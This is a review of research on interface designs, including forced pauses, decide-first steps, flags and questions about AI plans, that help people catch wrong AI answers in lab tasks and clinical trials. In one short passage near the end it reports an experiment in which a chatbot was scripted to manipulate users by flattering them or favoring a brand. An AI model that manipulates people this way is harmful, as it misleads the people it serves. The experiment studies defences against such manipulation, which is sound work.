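# Interfaces that help people catch errors in AI answers: forced checks and flagged claims

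## Why people accept wrong AI answers, and how researchers measure it

People who use AI systems for advice, research or writing often accept wrong answers they could have caught. Researchers in human-computer interaction use the term overreliance for accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance for rejecting correct advice that would have helped. Two kinds of interface design aim to reduce overreliance. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt quick acceptance by requiring the person to think, judge or look at something first. Flags mark parts of an AI answer for the reader to check.

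A small error in a copyright lawsuit shows what such designs have to catch. Music publishers were suing Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, over its alleged misuse of song lyrics to train the model. On April 30, 2025, Anthropic data scientist Olivia Chen submitted an expert declaration that relied on a real academic article. Ivana Dukanovic, an associate at Anthropic's law firm, had asked Claude for a properly formatted legal citation to that article, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Admits AI Caused Miscite in Expert Report in IP Suit* (2025). Claude's citation had the right publication, year and link but the wrong title and authors, according to a court filing by Dukanovic quoted in a Reuters report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Fortune (2025) reported that a manual review before submission missed the error.

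The citation looked like any other, and its link led to the right article, which could easily have passed for confirmation. A forcing function would have changed the lawyer's procedure, for instance by withholding the finished citation until Dukanovic had opened the article and typed in its title. A flag would have marked the title and the authors' names on the screen. The system could have chosen those words because they had a high uncertainty score (a number estimating how likely a word or claim is to be wrong), or because language models often get literature references wrong.

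A forced check works even when the software can't locate the error, but it takes the reader the same effort for every citation, good or bad. A flag takes less effort, but it helps only if it marks the error and the reader acts on it.

### From emergency medicine to AI interfaces

The term "cognitive forcing" comes from medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the emergency physician Pat Croskerry argued that thinking errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors can prevent many of them by monitoring their own reasoning. Croskerry proposed three levels of rules (universal, generic and specific), with the specific rules aimed at known pitfalls in diagnosis.

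Ten years later, *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) placed these rules within a wider class of forcing functions that vary in strength. Removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards makes one kind of error impossible. An explicit if-then rule is weaker, and gentle encouragement is weaker still. Cognitive forcing functions rely on the doctor to apply a rule deliberately and so consider alternatives. They include checklists, ruling out the worst possible diagnosis before settling on a likelier one, looking for evidence against one's first impression, and the diagnostic time-out, a planned pause to consider alternatives. The medical review *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* gives the example of a patient whose asthma treatment has not helped as much as expected. The doctor should stop and ask whether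 the diagnosis is right before considering what treatment to add.

Some emergency physicians do not read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves, so that another person's impression does not shape their own. Croskerry and colleagues classed this practice as a workplace strategy in their 2013 list, but it is especially close to a common forcing design that AI designers later built, in which people see the AI's recommendation only after making their own judgment.

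Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea into AI interfaces and tested it with a task about meals. They described three forms it could take: asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, slowing the process down, and letting people choose whether and when to see the recommendation. Software can impose the step every time, whereas a doctor has to remember the rule and notice when to apply it. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, found less evidence that doctors can recognize their biases in practice than that they can learn about them. The medical trials had mixed results on whether the step improves the judgement that follows.

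### Two kinds of thinking, and why explanations were not enough

All of these designs are based on a two-process account of thinking from cognitive psychology. System 1 is fast and intuitive, relying on shortcuts and familiar patterns, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful. Hartigan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a patient who has obesity, poorly controlled diabetes and a painful, warm, red leg. An experienced doctor may diagnose a skin infection almost at once because it fits the pattern. A careful history that turns up recent surgery, immobility and oral contraceptive use would make a blood clot a possible diagnosis too.

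People depend on System 1 because it is right most of the time. Hartigan and colleagues point out that System 2 cannot detect or correct every System 1 error, and that overconfidence can mislead deliberate reasoning too. So even when a forcing function gets a person to stop and think, they may reach the same wrong conclusion if they lack the knowledge to recognize the error.

Checking a long AI answer takes work, and it is easy to rely on System 1, or fast, intuitive thinking, instead. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers, Microsoft researchers Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu report that users often judge an answer's accuracy by its fluency, length and speed.

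Many researchers hoped that if the AI explained its reasoning, people would see where it failed and reject the answer. That requires people to study each explanation, and Buçinca and colleagues think they probably don't, because it takes the kind of effort people avoid. Instead, people seem to form a general view of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation raises it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarizes similar earlier findings that readers tend to believe long written explanations that sound plausible, without looking closely at their accuracy or logic.

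The experiments mostly fit this account. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. For half of the participants, the system also highlighted the words behind its prediction. When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 38.9% of the time with highlighting and 29.6% without, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Highlighting did not measurably help people reject bad advice. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer 69.5% of the time with highlighting and 71.9% without, which was not a significant difference.

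A more recent experiment with written explanations, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), had a similar result. It measured appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when its advice is better than one's own answer and not otherwise. Explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they changed people's willingness to follow the AI by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the AI is usually right, people can raise their score just by following it more often.

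How much people rely on an AI may depend on what they look at. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on the AI more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. These are correlations, and the one for explanations was small (r = 0.26). People who already trust an AI may be more willing to read its explanations.

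Explanations have also helped in some settings. Schemmer and colleagues tabulated five earlier studies and found positive, negative and null effects, depending partly on the type of explanation.

### The two-stage test

Much of the confusion in this field comes from mixing up three effects that a change to the interface can have. People may accept fewer wrong answers, accept fewer answers of any kind, or get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Only the last is a clear improvement, and the usual measures do not isolate it. Trust ratings record an attitude, and a person can trust an AI in general while rejecting a particular answer. The agreement rate combines agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones. Final accuracy shows whether people ended up with the right answer, but not how they reached it.

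Most researchers use a two-stage test in which the participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Schemmer and colleagues argue that without the first answer, a researcher cannot know whether someone who agreed with correct advice recognized it as correct or already held that view.

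For the same reason, the analysis leaves out cases in which the first answer already matched the advice. The remaining cases are disagreements, in which the person has to choose. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, sort the choices into four counts, which they used in a 400-person comparison of interface designs:

- PL, positive reliance on the AI: the person switches to the AI's answer and does better.
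- NS, negative self-reliance: the person does not follow the AI, though doing so would have improved the answer. This is underreliance.
- PS, positive self-reliance: the person does not follow the AI, and doing so would have made the answer worse or no better.
- NL, negative reliance on the AI: the person switches to the AI's answer and does worse or no better. This is overreliance.

Three measures follow from these counts.

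Relative reliance on the AI = PL / (PL + NS)

Relative self-reliance = PS / (PS + NL)

Appropriate reliance ratio = relative reliance on the AI / (1 − relative self-reliance)

Relative reliance on the AI is the share of helpful advice that people took. Relative self-reliance is the share of unhelpful advice that they turned down, so 1 minus that figure is the rate of overreliance. The appropriate reliance ratio is the rate at which people follow helpful advice divided by the rate at which they follow unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow both kinds equally often, so they are not telling them apart. A ratio above 1 means they follow helpful advice more often. The ratio should be read alongside the two rates, because someone who takes 10% of the helpful advice and 2% of the unhelpful advice scores 5 despite rejecting 90% of the helpful advice.

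Papers still define reliance differently, so their overreliance rates may not be comparable. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the same ratios under slightly different names and adds a switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues count self-reliance as correct only if the person's first answer was right. Bo and colleagues also include multiple-choice cases in which the person and the AI chose different wrong options, so they can count a decision about whether to rely on the AI as correct even when the final answer is wrong. An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis found in about 10 of their 22 studies, counts any wrong final answer that follows wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person was wrong to begin with.

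### A worked example

The figures below are invented. Suppose researchers collect 100 disagreements between people and an AI, and following the AI would help in 50 of them. They then add an intervention, such as a delay or a warning, and collect 100 more. The last column shows what might have happened instead if the intervention had improved people's judgement.

| Invented example | Before | After | A real improvement |
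|---|---|---|---|
| PL (took helpful advice) | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| NS (refused helpful advice) | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| PS (refused unhelpful advice) | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| NL (took unhelpful advice) | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| Relative reliance on the AI | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Correct reliance choices (PL + PS) | 45 | 45 | 55 |

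Overreliance falls from 70% to 50%, but people make the correct choice in 45 of 100 cases both before and after the intervention. They have become warier of all advice, rejecting ten more pieces of bad advice and ten more of good. The appropriate reliance ratio drops slightly. A paper that reported only the fall in overreliance would present the intervention as a success.

The result also depends on how often the AI is right. At the same rates, if following the AI would help in 90 of the 100 disagreements, the intervention reduces correct choices from 57 to 41, because it mostly leads people to reject good advice. If following the AI would help in only 10, correct choices rise from 33 to 49. In experiments, researchers often make the AI wrong far more often than it would normally be so that they can observe enough errors. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, had a model that was 86% accurate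 but selected reviews on which it was right half the time. An intervention that makes no overall difference under those conditions could do harm with a more accurate system.

Accepting a wrong answer from a very accurate system is not obviously a mistake. Passi and colleagues quote a thought experiment by Fok and Weld, in which a person who is usually right 60% of the time gets advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is clearly sensible, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong, but the four counts still score that occasion as overreliance.

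The counts assume that a person accepts or rejects advice as a whole, but a long answer can be partly right, as Claude's citation was. Researchers can instead score each claim separately and report error detection, the share of wrong claims that a person identifies as wrong. This figure has the same weakness as the overreliance rate, because a reader who rejects every claim detects every error. It is informative only alongside the share of correct claims that the reader rejected.

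### Why a study needs an unaided group

Comparing two AI interfaces shows which is better, but not whether people would have done better without AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. Their own participants did not meet this standard. Those who saw the highlighted words went from 53.9% correct on their first answers to 56.3% after the advice, which was not a significant gain over working alone. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% among those who got advice without highlighting.

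First answers can serve as an unaided baseline, as they did there, but asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is itself a cognitive forcing function. Every participant in a two-stage study, including those in the control group, has therefore already had one intervention. Bo and colleagues chose this format partly to get paid online participants to engage with the questions, and they warn that showing the advice together with the question can produce artificially high overreliance. A flag that adds nothing in a two-stage study might still help someone who reads the AI's answer first, as most chatbot users do. To test that, researchers have to drop the first answer and get the baseline from a separate group that works without AI, which is why Buçinca and colleagues included such a group.

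## Pauses and first judgements, in the laboratory and the clinic

In a decide-first design, as in the two-stage test, the person answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. The AI cannot influence the person's first answer, and when the two answers differ, the person has a specific reason to look more closely. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to be curious about why the AI disagreed with them. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after making up their own minds.

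A less demanding design shows the question at once and delays the AI's answer by some seconds. The person may use the time to form a guess and then check the AI's explanation against it, but they can also just wait.

With access on request, the AI's answer is hidden until the person clicks a button, which they can do at once, after thinking, or never. Unrequested advice that contradicts a person's own idea can provoke resistance, and people may read an explanation more carefully if they asked for it. In principle, this is the least intrusive of the three designs, since a person who clicks immediately gets the ordinary interface with one extra step.

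### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues compared these three designs with two ordinary AI interfaces and with no AI at all. Online participants saw photographs of meals. For each one, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor from another list of about ten. Someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient about 10% of the time and the best complete swap about 1%.

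The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. The simulated AI listed the ingredients it had supposedly recognized in the photograph and suggested four replacements for the one with the most carbohydrates, each with an estimated carbohydrate reduction and a flavor similarity. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing something already low in them. People could catch this error without technical knowledge, because the food was visible in the photograph but missing from the AI's list.

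The ordinary interfaces showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of them added the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. In the decide-first design, participants made both choices alone before they saw anything from the AI. In the delay design, they spent 30 seconds looking at a message that the AI was processing the image. In the on-request design, they had to click a button. The suggestion and the explanation then appeared together in all three, although *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes the explanation as coming first. None of the designs prompted people to consider why the AI might be wrong, although some later papers describe the experiment that way.

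The team recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed data from 199 of them. They dropped 49 who, in more than 55% of the questions, had chosen an ingredient that was not on the plate, and 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper leaves out. Each participant used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of every 12.

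| Share of answers | No AI | Ordinary AI interfaces | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Best complete swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best complete swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient, AI wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

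People who could find the right ingredient about half the time on their own found it only 8% of the time when an ordinary AI interface recommended a wrong one. Forcing recovered 19 of the 41 points they had lost. The last two rows are encouraging because overreliance fell by 16 points while the share of other wrong choices hardly changed. People who stopped following the AI mostly found the right ingredient instead of making a different mistake. The result was weaker for the complete swap, where overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

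Over all the questions, though, forcing did no better than the ordinary interfaces. As a rough estimate from the published averages, if the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, people found the right ingredient on about 72% of those with the ordinary interfaces and about 67% with forcing. That small loss on many questions nearly cancelled out the large gain on the few where the AI was wrong. The paper doesn't test the loss separately, and it may be noise, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also interprets the experiment as showing that forcing reduced reliance on correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones. At the same rates, with an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would do slightly worse with forcing (63%) than without it (66%). Anyone who had accepted every suggestion in the actual experiment would have found the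 right ingredient 75% of the time, well above either group.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, but this is weak evidence that they work equally well. The analysis covers 663 decisions on wrong advice across five AI interfaces, about 130 per interface, so it could have missed a moderate difference between deciding first and waiting 30 seconds.

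### Who gained, and what the ratings show

Designs that demand effort might help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues gave participants four items from the Need for Cognition questionnaire, which measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median score. Overall, the high-scoring half found the right ingredient on 67% of questions, compared with 44% for the low-scoring half.

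The table compares ordinary interfaces with forcing in each half. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The ratings use five-point scales and cover all the questions, including those the AI answered correctly.

| Measure | High half, ordinary | High half, forcing | Low half, ordinary | Low half, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 29%* | 9% | 26%* |
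| Best complete swap, AI wrong | 2% | 11%* | 3% | 6% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57%* | 50% | 37% |
| Trust in the AI | 3.89 | 3.56* | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would like to use it often | 3.75 | 3.44* | 3.73 | 3.86 |
| System seemed complex | 2.64 | 2.95* | 2.96 | 3.11 |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who already enjoy thinking, and that it could widen the gap between them and others. Later work, such as *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, repeats the conclusion without the detail. The evidence for it is fairly weak. The study split participants into halves by how much they enjoy thinking, and both halves got significantly better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. The effects on the complete swap and on overreliance were each significant in only one half, but the researchers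 tested the halves separately, and a significant result in only one of them does not establish that they differ. The low-scoring half also had less overreliance to remove, partly because they more often picked a wrong ingredient other than the AI's (38% of the time with the ordinary interfaces, against 16%).

The paper is also often remembered for a trade-off that its comparisons between interfaces do little to support. According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. But average trust was 3.91 with the ordinary interfaces and 3.72 with forcing, and preference was 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant. People found the task about equally difficult with both (2.86 and 2.84). Only perceived complexity rose significantly with forcing, from 2.64 to 2.95. The forcing designs did not differ measurably from one another in ratings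 or effects, so these results can't be used to rank them by popularity or effectiveness.

The claim rests mainly on correlations. Participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, and those who found the task harder were better at finding the right ingredient in those cases. But people who trust an AI would probably follow it more often whatever the interface, including when it is wrong, and trust was correlated with choosing the AI's wrong ingredient. The better evidence that forcing reduces goodwill is that trust and preference dropped among people high in Need for Cognition, who also benefited most clearly.

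### Doctors who pause without an AI

In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested the mnemonic SLOW in a randomized medical trial that involved no AI. Its letters stand for prompts to ask whether you are sure, look for what is lacking and what links the findings, consider the opposite, and consider the worst case. Medical students and doctors of all grades worked through ten written cases online, most of them built to trigger a known bias, while an on-screen clock counted up. After each case, the intervention group had to complete a checklist based on SLOW before continuing.

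The tool did not help. Participants with it got an average of 2.8 cases right, and those without it 3.1. The trial was small, because only 76 of the 300 people recruited gave usable answers, and the researchers had wanted about 168. O'Sullivan and Schofield had hoped for an improvement of ten percentage points, or one case in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 cases worse to 0.45 cases better, so a gain that large is unlikely among people who finished.

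The tool may not have slowed anyone down. The intervention group took about 24.5 minutes and the control group about 22.7, a difference that could be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people just clicked through the checklist.

The study also included interviews with 20 students and doctors who thought aloud as they worked, most of them using SLOW. Participants liked the tool. Some went back and reframed the problem, and some made their plans for the patient safer even when their diagnosis did not improve. A count of correct answers could miss these benefits. But doctors also felt that the tool had made them more accurate when it had no measurable effect on accuracy, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on users' impressions.

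Other medical trials have had similarly disappointing results. Hartigan and colleagues describe one in which trainee doctors told to slow down spent more time on their cases but were no more accurate. In another, a tool for catching biases in reading electrocardiograms did not reduce errors overall. But a mnemonic checklist improved medical students' diagnostic decisions in written cases, and mental health professionals trained in debiasing made fewer errors when diagnosing bipolar disorder in children.

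It can be hard to get doctors in a working hospital to pause. Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Reboot*, gave senior residents a pocket card for rethinking the case of any patient who still had no clear diagnosis 24 hours after admission. Over three months the residents used it for seven patients, spending about 20 minutes on each. They changed the leading diagnosis slightly more often than in the previous three months (58.7% against 53.1% after adjustment), but with so few patients the comparison means very little. The main reason they gave for not using the card was lack of time. Software could make the step compulsory, but residents would still need time to do it.

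### Doctors with an AI's advice

Many doctors already consult language models only when they choose to, and one trial suggests that this gives them limited protection against the models' errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT if they wished while working through six fictitious cases. About 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in ChatGPT's suggestions, and these physicians scored significantly lower. AI-Rx, a health newsletter, gives average scores of 73.3% with the flawed advice and 84.9% with sound advice. Because the control group could also consult ChatGPT,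 the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. No group received the advice automatically, so the trial cannot show whether having the choice helped. Even with that choice and the training, physicians did substantially worse when the advice was flawed than when it was sound.

A follow-up kept consultation optional and added information about how far to trust each answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without a two-part nudge. When physicians in the nudge group opened the AI panel, they saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light beside the recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models rated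 their confidence in the recommendation, and the light was red if their average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above, and green only at 100%. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

The recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The nudge group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best result in the clinical trials described here, but the light worked more like a flag on the whole answer than a pause, because nobody had to wait, write or decide first. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the light from the effect of the accuracy figure, and the combined score does not show whether physicians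 also rejected more of the sound advice.

*From tool to teammate*, by Everett, Bunning, Chen and colleagues, tested more directly whether the doctor or the AI should go first. Seventy clinicians diagnosed cases with a customized version of GPT-4, which gave its opinion either before or after the clinician did. In both arrangements, the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two opinions, with points of agreement and disagreement. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% with traditional resources. So there was no sign that having the clinician judge first improved the final diagnosis.

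One reason may be that the AI's second opinion was often not independent. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases examined afterwards, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI came second, and 3% of the time when it came first. The AI had instructions to reason independently, but it apparently anchored on what the clinician had written. Having the doctor decide first therefore protects the doctor from the AI's influence but can bias the AI. An interface could avoid this by withholding the doctor's diagnosis from the AI and showing the AI's answer only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

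Agreement also causes another problem. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. A doctor who has made a mistake and then sees the AI make the same one is therefore likely to feel reassured. *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presented 420 primary care physicians with a psychiatric case and found that they were significantly more likely to change their decision when the AI contradicted their initial assessment. Giving a first answer evidently does not stop doctors from changing their minds, but the study's result concerns how often they did so, not how often they were right to.

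Some trials have participants make a first decision before they get the AI's help, but don't test the effect of that step. In Yang, Zhang and Wang's *Bridging the experience gap* (2026), junior anesthesiologists in the AI group decided independently before they got the AI's help, while the comparison group worked without AI. Any difference between the groups reflects the combined effect of using the AI and deciding first.

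In radiology, the case for reading a scan before seeing the AI's suggestion is plausible but mostly indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A suggestion could not have influenced a reading made before it appeared. Hartigan and colleagues also cite a study in which additional independent readings of screening mammograms modestly increased the number of cancers found. But the Dratsch experiment varied only whether the suggestion was right, not when it appeared, so it doesn't show how many radiologists would have kept a correct first reading after seeing the AI disagree.

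*Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla and colleagues, 2026) is the closest clinical counterpart to the meal experiment. It tested three forcing designs on 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), none of the designs reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among participants low in Need for Cognition.

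Bias of this kind may be harder to catch than a missing ingredient, because a recommendation can look reasonable for each patient while the pattern across patients is unfair. Thinking harder about one patient does not reveal that pattern. Changing the form of the advice has worked better in a similar setting. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the same kind of system gave descriptive information instead.

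### What might explain the mixed results

The tasks differed in how much unused knowledge a pause could bring out. In the meal experiment, people working alone found the right ingredient in 49% of the cases that the AI got wrong, so forcing could draw on knowledge that many of them had. There was much less to draw on in the SLOW trial, where the control group solved about three in ten cases and only one participant in the whole trial was right on a case about base rates (how common a condition is to begin with). Error rates like these make it hard to believe that haste was the main problem, although O'Sullivan and Schofield argue that their cases needed no advanced knowledge. The studies of reflection that Hartigan and colleagues reviewed also suggest that the benefit of a pause depends on what people already know. In one of them, deliberate reflection improved residents' accuracy on complex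 cases but made medical students less accurate.

In the trials without AI, the misleading idea is the doctor's own first impression, which the doctor already holds when the checklist appears. A wrong AI answer comes from outside, so an interface can withhold the AI's answer until the person has formed a view. The failure of medical time-outs is therefore only weak evidence against decide-first designs for AI, but it is stronger evidence against a pause after the AI's answer is on the screen.

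*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Those with more time to decide were more likely to drop their own answer and accept the AI's. It also cites a comparison suggesting that, under time pressure, showing the recommendation before the first decision may give a better balance of speed and accuracy. An emergency team might reasonably choose that order and accept some overreliance.

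Finally, requiring more effort does not always improve on a well-timed warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or favoring a brand. With no intervention, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the writing in either direction. Even so, the specific, timely warning had a measurable benefit. The physicians' traffic light was also more specific than a general instruction to slow down, because it showed which recommendations most needed a second look.

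## Questions about the answer, and answers left incomplete

During a pause, people have to work out for themselves what to look for. Some forcing designs give them more direction through a question about the AI's output, such as what assumptions it depends on. Others leave out part of the output, which people then have to fill in.

### Two questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now write a step-by-step plan before they carry out a request. A reader who checks the plan can catch a misunderstanding early, but a plausible plan is as easy to accept without thought as a plausible answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help people notice its errors.

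The researchers recruited 214 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each of them five writing tasks. In each task, participants clicked a button to see a plan and a draft based on it. They all saw the same text, because the researchers had produced the plans and drafts in advance with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. The other two plans, for a library notice and a persuasive essay on importing prescription drugs, were sound.

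After reading the plan and draft, each group did something different:

- The assumptions group chose at least one step of the plan and said what assumptions lay behind it. They could pick from two options written by GPT-4o or type their own.
- The what-if group picked the most critical step and described in a few words what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
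- The control group clicked a button marked "Proceed".

The system did not mark any answer right or wrong. The table lists the three planted errors and options that the assumptions question offered for one step in each plan.

| Task | Error in the plan | Options in the assumptions question |
|---|---|---|
| Report on user reviews of an app | Emphasized the praise, though many reviews were negative | Praise keeps up the team's confidence, or a balanced view is more persuasive |
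| Summary of council minutes for the mayor | Left out the follow-up actions that the task asked for | Action items are not the focus, or a note of thanks is a polite ending |
| Summary of new research on Anne Frank's death, for the Anne Frank House | Added steps on themes and on the diary's symbolic importance | This audience requires her legacy, or no summary is complete without her diary's impact |

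Participants then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers compared it with the planted errors. Accepting a flawed plan or draft counted as overreliance on that task, and rejecting a sound one counted as underreliance. Participants knew that good feedback could earn a bonus, so even the control group had a reason to look for faults.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question, a significant difference (p = 0.008). The published effect size (a Cramér's V of 0.19) implies a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, unless overreliance was very rare or very common overall. But neither question differed significantly from having no question, which is the comparison a designer most needs. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for choosing the assumptions question over the what-if question than for adding either one. There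 was no sign that the assumptions question made people reject sound work. Underreliance was lowest in that group and highest in the control group, though none of those differences was significant.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the first. Across all five tasks, it reports "accuracy" of 33% with the assumptions question, 42% with both questions, 52% with none and 58% with the what-if question. This ranking is the exact reverse of the unadjusted one, yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the two as consistent and in places treat the adjusted figures as error rates. The most likely explanation is a labelling mistake. The adjusted results also show people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, whereas the unadjusted results show them doing worse.

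If the figures are error rates, the assumptions question cut mistakes from 52% to 33%, a large effect. But the paper gives two conflicting tests of that difference, one with p = 0.002 and the other with p = 0.33. Dropouts may also have affected the comparison. The researchers assigned people to groups in rotation, but 60 finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group.

Participants rated the workload of each task by mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they thought they had done. The average did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.39). When participants rated the questions themselves, they found the assumptions question less demanding than the pair (p = 0.01), but not significantly less so than the what-if question.

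### Why the assumptions question did better

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the assumptions question suits the way a plan is built. Every step depends on some assumption, so a reader can compare one step with the task without thinking through the whole plan. The what-if question requires people to imagine a different plan and work out how it would change the draft.

Interviews with 12 other people, who thought aloud as they worked, give this some support. One skimmed the draft report on the app reviews and did not know where to start checking. After reading the assumptions question, this person went back to a single step, which seemed to rely on information missing from the reviews. Another found the what-if question "more mental work than I expected". Both questions led people to read steps they had skipped and go back to the source material.

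The what-if question may also have drawn people's attention away from the error. It was about the most critical step, but the error could be in a minor one. In the council task, the error was a missing step, which nobody could select. And imagining what would go wrong without a step may persuade people that the step belongs there.

The comparison was uneven, though. The what-if question had the same wording in every task, while the assumptions question came with options tailored to each step, and some of those options nearly gave the error away. Anyone who opened the last step of the council plan saw the words "action items", which the plan had left out. In the faulty step of the app-review plan, people had to weigh praise against balance. Part of the advantage may therefore come from these hints, which would mean the design worked partly by flagging errors. To get the same benefit in a product,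 a model would have to write equally revealing options about errors that nobody had planted.

There is also little evidence that the two questions produced different kinds of thinking. When the researchers classified participants' comments, the assumptions group most often showed signs of testing alternatives, and the what-if group most often showed signs of examining premises. This pattern is the opposite of what the questions were meant to encourage, although the difference was not significant.

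Asking both questions had no measurable benefit. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the second question added effort and divided people's attention too much. The ratings of mental demand fit that explanation, but overreliance did not differ significantly between asking both questions and asking either one alone, so the experiment does not show that combining them is harmful.

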